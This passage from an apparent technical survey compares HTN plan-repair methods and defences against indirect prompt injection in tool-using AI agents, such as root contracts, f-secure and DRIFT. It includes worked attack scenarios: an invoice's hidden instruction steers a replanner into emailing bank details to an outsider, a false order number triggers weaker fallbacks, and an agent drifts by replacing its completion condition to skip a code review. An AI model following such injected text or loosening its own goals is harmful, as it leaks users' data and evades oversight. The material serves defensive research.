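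*HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) traces such failures to the planning model, which leaves out many details of the real system and can't predict outside events. Del Rosario and colleagues call a plan written once "inherently brittle" because it depends on every tool working and every result having the expected format.

An agent with a fixed network can handle some surprises without replanning. An assistant that expected to pay a bill can send a query instead, as long as its calls still fit method C. Replanning starts when the agent has committed to particular steps that it can't or shouldn't carry out.

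### Five kinds of replanning

Let L be the set of permitted sequences for the job, h the calls the agent has already made, and f the calls it makes under the new plan. The whole run is h followed by f. The table starts with the kind of replanning that loosens the limit least.

| Kind of replanning | What the new plan must satisfy | Is the whole run still permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Another existing method for a task not yet begun | h followed by f is in L | Yes |
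| Repair that takes past calls into account | h followed by f is in L | Yes |
| Restart from the current state | f is in L, whatever h was | Not always |
| Task insertion | h followed by f contains a sequence in L, possibly with other calls around and between its steps | Often not |
| New methods or plans from a model | Whatever the model's new rules require | No guarantee |

Planning researchers often use "replanning" only for the restart, and "plan repair" for changes to the unexecuted part of an existing plan.

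### Another existing method

Suppose the assistant must handle two invoices in order. It pays the first by method A and plans to use method A for the second. Before it starts the second, that invoice's supplier loses its good standing, so the assistant switches to method B. The resulting sequence, method A then method B, is one of the nine that the network permitted from the start.

This works in general for tasks with a strict order, because the calls already made belong to tasks whose methods haven't changed, and the new method comes from the same library.

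The agent can also choose its fallbacks in advance. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest adding branches to the original plan, such as "if Tool A fails, attempt Tool B", so that the agent can recover from a foreseeable failure without calling its planner. In a task network, each fallback is one more method. But an attacker who can make a call fail can also trigger the fallback. If the assistant searches by supplier name whenever it finds no match for an order number, the sender of a false invoice can force this weaker search by printing a bad order number on the invoice.

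### Repair that takes the past into account

Changing a task's method is harder once the task is under way, because the new method must also fit the calls already made. Höller and colleagues include this in their definition of a correct repair, which requires the repaired plan to come from the original starting network and begin with exactly the actions the agent has executed.

They enforce this by rewriting the planning problem and giving it to an ordinary HTN planner:

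1. For each executed action aᵢ, they add a copy that requires a marker fact lᵢ₋₁, deletes it and adds the next marker, lᵢ. Only l₀ is true at the start, so the copies can run only in the order of the original actions.
2. The copy of the last executed action also makes the unexpected change to the state, such as closing a road.
3. Every ordinary action requires the final marker, so no new action can run until the planner has replayed the whole past.
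4. Wherever a method contains an executed action, the planner may use the copy instead.

The planner must fit every copy of a past call into some method, so that the past and future calls together form a permitted sequence. That method can differ from the one that produced the call. For example, suppose the assistant has read an invoice and looked up the supplier under method A, and the order then turns out to be closed. Those two calls can become the first two steps of method C. The assistant then sends a query, and the run is an ordinary instance of method C.

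Sometimes no such repair exists. Suppose the assistant has requested approval under method B and the manager refuses. No other method starts with `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `request_approval`, and the only remaining step is a payment that the assistant may not make. The assistant has to stop, as the department would want here, but the same restriction can also block harmless recoveries.

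*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in a set of satellite problems. An instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at its target. The obvious remedy is to calibrate it again, but the library allows calibration only as a step followed by an observation, so no permitted plan contains two calibrations without an observation between them.

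Three repair programs received the same plans and disturbances. One, an implementation of the model transformation, solved between 60% and 85% of the satellite problems and proved that the rest had no repair under its definition. The other two, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, solved all of them because they use a looser definition of repair.

In Openstacks, a manufacturing domain, by contrast, the transformation solved every problem. The researchers had added an action that resets a failed order, and the methods there put few restrictions on the choice of actions. An accounts department can similarly write recovery steps into the library before deployment, such as a method that checks a payment's status after a timeout. In *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, Bansod, Patra and colleagues warn more generally that replanning during a run may fail or produce plans that perform badly unless someone has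 written the methods carefully for unexpected states.

### Restarting from the current state

A simpler agent discards the old plan and plans the job again from its current state. Without a hierarchy this usually works, since past actions matter only through their effects on the state. In an HTN, the methods may also require certain actions to occur together, and an agent that restarts can lose track of which actions belong together.

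Höller and colleagues illustrate this with a car that crosses a city centre. The driver owes one toll payment for each road segment driven inside the centre and pays on leaving. The original plan has three such segments and three payments. After the first segment, the driver finds the next road closed, and the planner starts again from the car's current position. The new plan has three more segments and three payments, so the driver travels four segments but pays for only three. Each plan is correct, but the methods would never produce the run as a whole. The transformed problem records the first segment, and its plan includes the fourth payment.

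In the accounts department, a restart could cause a double payment. If `pay` times out after the bank has accepted the money, an assistant that restarts HandleInvoice will read the invoice, look up the supplier and pay again. The precondition "bill outstanding" prevents this only if the monitor's record is accurate, which it may not be after a timeout. LEANGUARD's record of pending calls would prevent the second payment.

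With restarts, a run consists of any number of unfinished attempts followed by a complete one. No attempt can include `delete_mail`, and each must still follow some method's order. But limits on the total number of calls no longer hold. The original methods allow at most four calls and one email per invoice, while an assistant that restarts after every failure could send a new query each time. A dishonest recipient could trigger these repeat emails by having its mail server report a delivery failure after receiving the message.

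The designer could try to write methods that are safe to restart from every state, or have the software that runs the plan add the missing obligations. Höller and colleagues consider both options worse than a repair system that accounts for the actions already executed. The first option requires the designer to foresee every intermediate state, and the second puts some of the rules outside the library.

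### SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER keep most of the plan and retry only the part that failed. This puts them between a full restart and a repair that stays consistent with every past call.

*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes how SHOPFixer finds the part of a plan that needs replanning. While planning, SHOPFixer records causal links, which connect an action that makes a fact true to a later task that needs that fact. When something unexpected makes the fact false, SHOPFixer finds the first task that depended on it and replans the compound task above that one. It can't undo actions already executed, so it keeps them unchanged at the start of the plan.

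*Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* (Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, 2023) presents IPyHOPPER, which repairs plans without recording causal links. When an action fails, IPyHOPPER replans the task directly above it, then simulates the rest of the plan to look for further failures. It repairs those too, moving further up the hierarchy when a smaller repair won't work.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER differ from the model transformation when a task fails halfway. Suppose a task has two methods, one with the steps a, b, c and the other with a′, b′, c′. The agent executes a and b, but then c becomes impossible. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can start the task again with the second method, which gives the run a, b, a′, b′, c′. The model transformation rejects this repair because no method produces that sequence.

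| Repair method | Calls already made | Can it retry a half-finished task from the start? | Conditions it checks in the remaining plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transformation | Must belong to the repaired plan's methods | Only if the library permits the repetition | Actions and methods |
| SHOPFixer | Stay in the record but may belong to no method in the repaired plan | Yes | Actions and methods |
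| IPyHOPPER | Stay in the record but may belong to no method in the repaired plan | Yes | Actions, and only those methods that it replans |

Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter definition is arguably more correct, but argue that it also rules out repairs people would find natural. Retrying is usually harmless for a satellite, but when an assistant has already sent money or confidential text, the abandoned part of the task may be what the security limit should have counted.

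Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer can't. This is because IPyHOPPER checks the preconditions of the remaining actions but not those of the methods it leaves unchanged. Suppose method A requires a supplier in good standing, but `pay` does not. If the second invoice's supplier loses that status while IPyHOPPER is repairing the first invoice's plan, IPyHOPPER may keep method A for the second invoice. A monitor that rechecks method A's condition when work on the second invoice begins would catch this, as would a precondition on `pay`.

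### Task insertion

All the repairs so far use only actions that some method supplies. Task insertion lets the planner add others. As Geier and Bercher define it, the methods first decompose the starting task into a network of actions, and the planner may then add any number of actions and ordering constraints. Their main reason for allowing this is a common criticism of HTN planning, that an agent can't respond well to situations that whoever wrote the methods didn't foresee.

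If actions have no preconditions, a sequence is a solution whenever it contains the steps of a sequence that the methods produce, in the same order, even if other actions come before, after or between them. Höller and colleagues point out in their 2014 work on planning languages that the set of solutions can then no longer be finite, because the planner can always add another action.

The effect on HandleInvoice is large even for short runs. The strict network permits only one four-call sequence, method B. The count with insertion follows.

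| Sequences of four calls | Count |
|---|---|
| Contain method A's three calls in order | 29 |
| Contain method C's three calls in order | 29 |
| Contain both, and so appear in both rows above | 2 |
| Permitted in total | 29 + 29 − 2 = 56 |

The first 29 sequences come from adding a fourth call to method A's three. Eight tools and four possible positions give 32 combinations, but three are duplicates, because adding a second `pay` just before the existing one gives the same sequence as adding it just after, and the same is true of the other two calls. Method C works the same way. The two sequences that appear in both groups start with `read_invoice` and `look_up_supplier` and end with `pay` and `send_mail` in either order. Method B adds nothing to the total because it already contains all of method A's calls.

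The 56 sequences include one that pays twice, one that requests approval only after paying, and several that delete a message. The share of possible sequences that contain method A or method C grows with length, reaching about 60% at 20 calls. The strict network permits no sequence of that length for a single invoice.

These figures understate the problem for a monitor that checks calls one at a time. Whatever the assistant has done so far, it can still read the invoice, look up the supplier and pay, and the complete run will then contain method A. Every partial run is therefore the beginning of a permitted sequence, so the monitor has no grounds to block any call. It can only check at the end that the required steps took place, because the network no longer restricts what else the assistant does.

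Insertion also removes the rules that depend on recursion, such as PayBatch's match between approval requests and payments. With insertion, one request followed by two payments is a solution, because it contains one request followed by one payment. Höller and colleagues prove that planning with task insertion produces only regular languages, which can't express that match for batches of every size. Their proof uses the fact that every solution contains a sequence from the methods with at most m^|C| actions, where m is the size of the largest method and |C| is the number of compound tasks. The planner can insert everything that repeated recursion would have added.

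Preconditions still apply to inserted actions. If `pay` requires the fact "bill approved" and deletes that fact when it runs, the planner can't insert a second payment without a second approval. But a designer who allows unrestricted insertion has to prevent each kind of harm with a precondition, and any action without a suitable precondition is available at every point in the run.

A planner that allows insertion can also fail to complete an interrupted job. Höller and colleagues note in their repair paper that a planner could treat the calls already made as insertions and start again. If one of those calls was a required action that can happen only once, the planner has to include it again and finds no plan. For example, if the assistant had already paid a bill, it could not start again and complete method A.

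### Inserting only some actions

There is a good practical case for a limited form of task insertion. In *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2025), Pantůčková and Barták present what they describe as the first implemented planner for this kind of problem. It can insert only actions from a chosen subset.

In one example, a truck at location 1 must deliver a package from location 2 to location 3. The method contains only the steps "load at location 2" and "unload at location 3", and the planner inserts the two drives. Whoever writes the method doesn't have to describe how to find a route, which could require many methods that have little to do with deliveries.

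The planner first uses an Earley parser to derive a sequence of actions from the methods, ignoring preconditions. An ordinary non-hierarchical planner then tries to make that sequence executable. Each required action passes a token to the next, so the second planner must keep every required action in order and may add only actions from the chosen subset. If it fails, the parser derives another sequence.

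Pantůčková and Barták tested this on 36 transport problems whose optimal plans had 8 to 564 actions, mostly movements. They also wrote ten problems in which an agent makes pizzas from recipes that don't mention fetching the ingredients. One version of the planner adds all the missing actions at once and can guarantee the shortest plan. Another version fills each gap as it finds it. It was faster on half of the pizza problems, but its plans often included a separate trip for each ingredient.

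The accounts department could use the same idea by allowing only `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `look_up_supplier` to be inserted. HandleInvoice then permits 23 sequences of four calls instead of 56: eleven extensions of method A, eleven of method C, and method B. None of them adds a payment, a message or a deletion, and the monitor can again block any of those calls that come at the wrong moment. IPIGuard's extra reading calls are similar. However, the extra lookups bring more outside text into the model's input, so the choices and values that the network leaves open need as much protection as before.

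### Missing methods supplied by a model

Restricted insertion can't help if the missing step is a payment or a message. Some agents instead ask a model to write the missing part of the plan. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a planner that does this when it has no methods of its own left to try.

ChatHTN begins like an ordinary HTN planner, trying each available method for the next compound task. If none leads to a plan, it does the following:

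1. It sends ChatGPT the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the definitions of the available actions, and asks for a breakdown into subtasks.
2. It sends a second query asking ChatGPT to translate the answer into a list of those actions.
3. It adds the list to the plan, followed by a verifier task.
4. It continues planning. If an action can't run or the verifier task fails, it rejects the suggestion.

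In ChatHTN, unlike in standard HTN planning, compound tasks have effects. For example, the effect of transporting a package is that the package is at its destination. The verifier task is an artificial action that changes nothing and has the compound task's effects as its preconditions, so it can run only if those effects hold after the model's steps.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that any plan ChatHTN returns is sound, meaning that every action can run when its turn comes and each compound task achieves its stated effects. They also put verifier tasks after the hand-written methods because they had found, to their surprise, that a decomposition from the model could interact with correct methods to produce a plan that failed its task.

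The researchers tested ChatHTN on package delivery, household chores and search and rescue. With a complete method library, ChatHTN never called the language model. When they removed a single method or all the methods for one task, ChatHTN found a plan in every reported case, sometimes after several of the five attempts allowed. When they made a problem unsolvable, the model still generated steps, but they all failed the checks.

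For a security limit, the difficulty is that many different sequences achieve the same effects. Suppose HandleInvoice has the single effect "bill paid". The following plan passes its verifier task, provided that every action's preconditions hold:

`search_mail`, `send_mail`, `delete_mail`, `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `pay`

The assistant has leaked a message, deleted the evidence and paid the bill, but the verifier checks only whether the bill was paid. A plan that omits `request_approval` also passes, unless `pay` requires an approval. ChatHTN's fallback permits much the same plans as the catch-all network, which can produce any sequence of calls, except that the final state must pass a test.

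A designer could add negative effects, such as "no message has gone to an outsider". That works only for harms that someone has thought of and that are still recorded in the state when the task ends. The checks also use the predicted effects of each action, so they don't guarantee what a bank or mail server will do.

ChatHTN also treats every missing method as a gap in its knowledge, although a designer may have left one out on purpose. If its actions included taking driving lessons and a test, it could give the traveller without a licence the plan that the designer had excluded.

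The experiments had no attacker, and the states contained only symbolic facts. If an agent read documents, the state sent to the model could include text from an invoice, and a hostile sender could use that text to influence the new decomposition. If the agent then stored the decomposition as a method, as the extended version of ChatHTN does, it would carry over to later runs.

### The replanning loop that reads tool output

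Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a more general loop for plan-first agents. After each step, a replanner, which is another call to a language model, receives the original objective, the original plan, and every step so far with its outcome. It then decides whether to continue, write a new plan, or declare the job complete.

Tool output reaches the planner through that history. In their design for LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, the history is a list called `past_steps`. With an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, a run could go as follows:

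1. The planner reads the user's request and writes three steps: read the invoice, look up the supplier, pay.
2. The executor reads the invoice and adds the result to `past_steps`. The hidden instruction may now be in the list, but the planner hasn't seen it.
3. The supplier's name on the invoice is invented, so the lookup finds nothing. The executor adds this outcome as well.
4. The replanner receives `past_steps` to work out what went wrong. At this point the hidden instruction reaches a model that can add steps.
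5. The replanner writes a new plan that searches the mailbox for bank details and emails them to a "verification" address. The executor carries it out.

The sender has both caused the failure that triggers replanning and supplied the text that the replanner reads, so replanning only after failures would offer limited protection.

The change also shows up in the notation used earlier for plan-first agents. Leaving out the tool descriptions, with u for the user's request, M for the model and r₁ to rₖ for the results so far:

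Original plan: P = M(u)

Revised plan: P′ = M(u, P, r₁, …, rₖ)

The revised plan, unlike the original, can depend on what the attacker wrote. If the replanner runs after every call and can rewrite every remaining step, the agent is effectively back in a free-form loop.

Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan-first agent's control flow as "locked in" before the agent reads untrusted data, but they also recommend replanning for production systems. With replanning, the control flow is locked in only until the replanner reads `past_steps`. Their sample LangGraph code has no replanning step, so its plan stays fixed. The code also gives the executor only the tool named in the current step. This restriction is useful, but it would not stop the attack above if someone added the replanner, because the new plan would name `search_mail` and `send_mail`, and the executor would receive each tool when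 its step came.

The code also stores the executor model's final message about each step, not the tool's raw output. The message might accidentally omit an instruction hidden in that output, or it might equally restate the instruction in the agent's own words, which could make it look more trustworthy to the replanner.

In an agent with a fixed library, the same replanner could do much less harm, because the monitor would block the call to `search_mail`. That protection lasts only as long as the replanner can't change the library or substitute its own plan for the one the monitor enforces.

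## Replanning that stays within an approved task

A fixed method library limits what a hijacked replanner can do, but it also blocks every harmless plan that nobody wrote a method for. A designer can instead let a model write new plans and have each change checked, before it takes effect, against a limit that stays the same for the whole task. The protection then depends on what does the checking and whether hostile text can reach that checker.

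### Separating the plan from the limit

The position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, March 2026) distinguishes an agent's plan, which describes how it may complete a task, from its policy, which sets out what it is allowed to do. In its design, an orchestrator writes both and an approver reviews them. An executor turns the plan into tool calls, and an enforcer checks each call against the policy.

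An enforcer can apply a bad policy perfectly, so anything the approver wrongly lets through becomes permitted. In the accounts department, the enforcer is the monitor, and the approver is the person who reviewed the method library before the first invoice arrived. If the policy can change during a run, something has to approve each change while hostile documents are already in the system.

Xiang and colleagues argue that many agents need this flexibility. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plot last week's sales, and the agent plans to fetch the figures from an address on the billing server. The server replies that the address no longer exists because a newer version has replaced it. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failing call. A designer might foresee that failure and add a branch for it, but debugging is harder to plan for, because each failed test determines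 where to look next and each patch changes the next failure. The policy may also have to change, for example if an agent investigating a crash discovers halfway through that the evidence is in a log it has no permission to read.

The argument covers general-purpose agents, and Xiang and colleagues explicitly exclude agents with predefined workflows. Most invoices follow a few known routes, so the accounts assistant needs new plans only for exceptions.

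### A fixed contract and changing goals

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, work out such a limit in detail. Before the run, the person or organisation that the agent works for approves a root contract, which specifies:

- the permitted sequences of effects, where an effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment;
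- the states that the agent must never bring about;
- the resources it may use, such as one customer's account;
- its outstanding obligations, such as getting a review;
- the condition that must hold when the task is finished.

Below the contract, the agent keeps a graph of goals, each with a list of the effect sequences it could still produce. The agent may add a subgoal, replace one, hand one to another worker or combine several. Each change creates a new version of the graph. The model can use any wording in its free-text goal descriptions, because the checker reads only structured fields.

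Every proposed change needs a witness, which is structured evidence that the change stays within the contract. An ordinary program examines it and allows the change only if:

1. the change belongs to this contract and refers to the current versions of the graph, the policy and the relevant facts;
2. every sequence it could lead to is one that the parent goal and the contract still permit after the effects so far;
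3. no such sequence passes through a forbidden state or breaks a condition that must hold throughout;
4. it uses no resources beyond the parent goal's and drops no unmet obligation;
5. completing the new subgoals and any remaining work would still achieve what the parent goal requires.

The second condition can use the notation from the discussion of replanning. Let h be the effects so far, L the sequences the contract permits, and K the sequences a goal could still produce. Then

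K(new) ⊆ K(parent) ∩ {f : h followed by f is in L}

Repair that accounts for past calls has the same requirement for the whole run. Here, though, the checker examines every sequence the new goal might produce, not just one repaired plan.

If the program finds a violation, it denies the change. If it lacks the information to decide, it returns "indeterminate", which also blocks the change. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared the witness, the run pauses until the agent gets a new authorisation.

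Even after a goal is approved, the monitor authorises each effect separately. Before each one, it checks again that the goal is active, that its witness is current and that the effect comes next in a permitted sequence. It then issues a single-use reservation for that exact effect. A policy change cancels the reservation if it is still unused. If the agent repeats a completed request, the monitor returns the old receipt instead of running the effect again, so retrying a payment would not pay the bill twice.

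### Selecting, reviewing and routing

Zhu and Wang illustrate the design with an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent may select unreviewed code, record a review and route production traffic to the selected code. The contract forbids production traffic from reaching unreviewed code.

| Version of the run | Effects in order |
|---|---|
| Safe | Select unreviewed code, record a review, route production traffic |
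| Drifted | Select unreviewed code, route production traffic |

After selecting the code, the agent replans. In the safe version, it adds a subgoal for the review. In the drifted version, it replaces the parent goal's completion condition with "production responds", which it can satisfy without a review. The checker rejects this replacement when the agent proposes it, before any traffic moves.

A list of allowed effects, like a list of allowed tools, can't distinguish the two versions, because it doesn't account for earlier steps.

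The accounts department could write a contract that is looser than its method library. It might permit one payment per bill, require approval for payments of £1,000 or more, and allow standard queries to a supplier's address on record. If a manager refused a bill under method B, the library would contain no method for continuing. Under the contract, a model could propose a new subgoal to query the supplier, and the checker would allow it. If a hidden instruction made the model propose emailing bank details to a stranger, the checker would block the email.

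The looser contract also permits actions the library did not. For example, injected text might lead the model to send a needless query at a point where no method includes one. Any action the author forgot to restrict is available to every new plan, while a strict task network would have excluded it.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove that the effects of a run always form a permitted sequence, and that no effect the monitor allows leads to a forbidden state. New goals also can't widen the agent's resources or discard an unmet obligation. The theorem makes eight assumptions:

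1. Every protected effect goes through the monitor.
2. The effect that a tool carries out is the one the monitor checked.
3. The model of the environment includes every relevant result an effect might have.
4. Each goal's list includes every sequence the goal can actually produce.
5. The checker applies its conditions correctly.
6. Version changes, graph changes and effects take place in a single order, with no gap between a check and the effect it authorises.
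7. The initial goal satisfies the contract.
8. One principal and one contract govern the whole run.

The proof goes step by step through a run. At the start, every sequence the agent could produce is safe. After the agent carries out an effect, what remains is the rest of a sequence the checker has already examined. If the agent changes a goal, the new sequences must pass the same check, so neither kind of step can take the run outside the contract.

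The theorem holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the changes. This is much stronger protection than trusting a replanner to ignore hostile text. But the attacker could still choose anything the contract permits. Zhu and Wang leave it to other controls to track where values come from, so the department would also need bindings or information-flow labels.

A second theorem shows that if the agent closes the root goal, the contract's final condition holds, so the agent can't finish by substituting an easier goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an acceptable plan, and an attacker can stall a run by causing one rejected proposal after another.

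### Results on 96 constructed cases

To test the design, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 workflows, each with a benign and a drifted version that shared the same contract, starting state and tools. The full mechanism completed all 48 benign cases and stopped all 48 drifted ones without reaching a forbidden state. In 38 of the drifted cases, it rejected the change before the agent had produced any effect. In five, it let a permitted beginning run and then blocked an effect that came in the wrong order. In the other five, it paused the run because the agent's evidence was out of date.

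| Check | Drifted cases stopped in time, of 48 | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed effects | 4 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 4 | 33 |
| History-aware check of past and proposed effects | 37 | 0 |
| Full mechanism | 48 | 0 |

All four checks completed every benign case. Inspecting the final state revealed the 33 violations, but only after they had happened.

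The history-aware check is the most informative comparison. It received the permitted sequences, the effects so far, the proposed continuation and the forbidden states, and it let 11 drifted cases through. In five, the agent had widened the resources it could use, and in another five it had relied on outdated evidence. In the last, it had combined subgoals without the required evidence about their order. None of the 11 reached a forbidden state. They got through because the check had no information about resources, versions or combined goals, so the result shows that this information matters, but it doesn't show that the full mechanism reasons better when given the same information.

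Zhu and Wang wrote the contracts, the drifted changes and the correct answers themselves. The 48 workflows reduce to 25 distinct structures, and half of the workflows borrow the shape of a task from a public benchmark, but not its prompts or results. Tests in such a finite domain can show that the software follows its rules and that each rule has a purpose. In a separate model of the protocol, removing any one of 13 protections produced a violation. The tests cannot show how often a real agent drifts, or whether a busy accounts department would write a contract without gaps. The decisions also didn't require a language model, so there was none that an attacker could manipulate.

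The checker takes a median of 0.08 milliseconds to judge a change, but it lists every possible sequence. The prototype accepts at most 256 sequences per goal and 64 effects per sequence. If the department registered its three lookup tools as effects, an investigation of exactly five lookups would have 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, which is within the limit, but one of six lookups would have 729. The department can leave lookups out of the contract, but then the contract doesn't limit what they reveal to an outside server.

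### Keeping untrusted results from the planner

A designer can also let the planner choose each next step but hide from it anything an outsider might have written. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents a system called f-secure that does this. Its planner writes one step at a time, and an executor carries out each step before the planner writes the next. Between steps, a monitor labels each result as trusted or untrusted. The planner can read trusted results, but it sees only a reference, such as "output of step 1", in place of each untrusted one. It can pass that reference to a later step without reading the result itself.

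In one test, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wants the agent to send the budgets to an outside address. The planner reads the colleagues' emails, without ever seeing the attacker's, and decides to notify the manager.

Wu and colleagues prove a property called execution trace non-compromise. If π is the sequence of steps, q the user's request, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of data that differ only in their untrusted parts, then

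Pr(π | q, Q₁) = Pr(π | q, Q₂)

An attacker who can change only untrusted data therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. No component has to judge whether a new step is malicious, because hostile text never reaches the model that writes the steps.

On the InjecAgent benchmark, the basic attacks succeeded against ordinary ReAct agents in 17.4–51.6% of cases, depending on the model. None succeeded against f-secure with any of the four models. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result in this test as untrusted, so none reached the planner, and the zero success rate follows from the design. In separate tests of usefulness, GPT-4 Turbo with f-secure got the final result right in 95–100% of cases across three sets of tasks, compared with 90–100% for the ReAct agent. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

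The guarantee depends heavily on the labels. If the department trusted all messages from colleagues, a colleague could pass hostile text to the planner by forwarding a supplier's email. A failed step may also give an outsider some influence, because f-secure then calls the planner for another step. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on tool availability.

For the accounts assistant, f-secure would hide too much from the planner. The invoice is untrusted, and so is the result of looking up the supplier's name printed on it. The planner couldn't read the total or find out whether the supplier was known, so it couldn't choose between methods A, B and C. It could still respond to a manager's refusal if the designer labelled the approval system's answer as trusted. The values are less well protected than the steps because f-secure doesn't check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call,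 as Girrens and Wang point out. The forged account attack could therefore still work.

### Letting a model approve the change

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, allow an agent to depart from its plan after it has read outside data. Their system works as follows:

1. A planner reads only the user's request. It writes the shortest list of calls that should complete the task, with a checklist for each call's arguments.
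2. A validator compares every proposed call with the list and the checklist, and allows the call if it matches.
3. If a call departs from the list but only reads data, the validator allows it automatically.
4. If the departure would change data or affect someone outside, a model judges whether it still serves the user's request. This model sees the request, the original list and the current list. If it approves, the call becomes part of the plan. Otherwise the agent asks the user.
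5. After each call, another model looks for instructions in the result that conflict with the user's request, and the software masks them before the result enters the agent's memory.

The judge in step 4 doesn't read the invoice, but the model that proposes the new call does, except for any text the software has masked. Hostile text in the invoice can therefore influence which change the model proposes to the judge. Approving read calls automatically has the same weakness as in IPIGuard, because the web address in a read call can leak a secret.

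Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time in tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan and judged changes | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Fixed plan, judged changes and masking | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Allowing changes to the plan recovered about three-quarters of the lost task completion but more than doubled the attack success rate. Masking then brought that rate below the fixed plan's. The improvement depends on a model that reads the hostile text directly, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past it.

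Li and colleagues tried two such attacks, one written by hand and one improved by automated search. The overall success rate rose only to about 2%, but on banking tasks the handwritten attack raised it from 4.9% to 7.6%. Both attacks targeted the masking model, which Li and colleagues considered the only part an attacker could target. Xiang and colleagues, including Chaowei Xiao, who also worked on DRIFT, disagree. They argue that an attacker could steer the agent's calls so that a harmful change looks reasonable to the judge. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to send an email to "confirm the account details" before payment. A judge model given only the list of calls and a request to deal with the invoice could accept the extra `send_mail` as a routine check.

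DRIFT does show the value of giving the judge a narrow question. Progent, the rule-based system in the earlier adaptive tests, has a model decide when its rules should change and what the new ones should be. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Progent and 1.7% against DRIFT. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Progent's rate rose to 9.4% while DRIFT's stayed at 1.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that even a small model can sort tools into those that read and those that write, and answer yes or no about a change.

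Xiang and colleagues would restrict the judge further. It would receive only a structured description of the change, such as the old and new addresses on the billing server, and never the raw text from the environment. Fixed rules would handle everything they can, and a model would decide only whether the user's task justifies the change. They accept that this gives no complete guarantee, and aim to make simple attacks fail and difficult ones require a lot of effort.

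Even with structured input, it can be unclear what the user would accept. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to look into a bug report, which includes a command that downloads and runs a script to reproduce the bug. Running the command is relevant to the task but might give an attacker the developer's passwords. Xiang and colleagues would involve a person in such cases.

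The position paper includes no experiments, and existing benchmarks would provide little evidence for or against its claims. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or policy. On six open-ended AgentDojo tasks that Li and colleagues selected, the completion rate was 17.8% for DRIFT, 0% for CaMeL, and 25.7% for an undefended agent.

The designs differ most in what remains if hostile text takes over the model that proposes changes.

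| Design | What approves a change | Has the approver read untrusted text? | What still holds if the proposing model is hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free replanning from tool output | The replanner itself | Yes | Nothing, unless a separate monitor holds a fixed limit |
| Root contract | A program | No, only structured fields | Every limit in the contract |
| f-secure | No approver; the planner sees only trusted results | No, if the labels are right | Nothing in the order of steps, so the labels must keep hostile text out |
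| DRIFT | A program for planned calls and reads, a model for other changes | No, but it judges calls proposed by a model that has | Only what the judge refuses |
| Structured review proposed by Xiang and colleagues | Rules, a model or a person | No, only a structured change | Any fixed rules, plus what the reviewer refuses |

Zhu and Wang's checker returns the same result each time a forbidden change is retried, provided the contract and facts stay the same, but a model acting as judge may return a different one when the attacker rearranges the calls. SPA avoids this problem by never letting its planner revise a rejected plan, but then it can't recover when a legitimate plan fails.

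### Producing a compliant new plan

Rejecting a bad change to the plan doesn't give the agent a good one. Dantas and colleagues found that most of the enforcement systems they surveyed block the action or abort the task when they detect a violation. The only partial exception was Agent-C, which applies rules about the order of actions while a model is writing a tool call and steers it to a compliant call. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces one call at a time and doesn't construct the rest of the plan. Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning as an open problem.

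Other systems can repair longer stretches of a plan, but they are designed to complete tasks, not to resist attackers. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each plan on a model of its surroundings. If a robot is too far away to grasp an object, GAVEL adds a step to move closer. If the object is in a closed container, it adds steps to go to the container and open it. It returns the problem to a language model only when it can't find a repair using the model of its surroundings. GAVEL chooses these additions, which are a form of task insertion, because they make the plan work. A planner in the accounts department that used the same criterion might add an extra payment.

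In *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds the earliest step that its evidence doesn't support, keeps everything before it, and rewrites the rest. The agent then checks its final output against all the task's constraints. This avoids discarding correct work, but a check on the final output comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone through.

A root contract could make both kinds of repair safer, since its checker can test a proposal regardless of where it came from. After a failed payment, a repair program or a language model could generate several ways to continue. Before the assistant acted, the checker would discard any that broke the contract. If none remained, the department would have to approve a new contract or handle the bill itself. Zhu and Wang treat a new contract as the start of a new run, which may include earlier effects only if the new contract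 explicitly accepts them.

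## What fixed plans cost in completed tasks and human approvals

Someone in the accounts department has to spend time on every bill the assistant hands back and every approval it requests. A fixed method library leads to more bills being handed back but can reduce the number of approvals. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how many requests have steps that someone can write down beforehand.

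### Invoices and software faults

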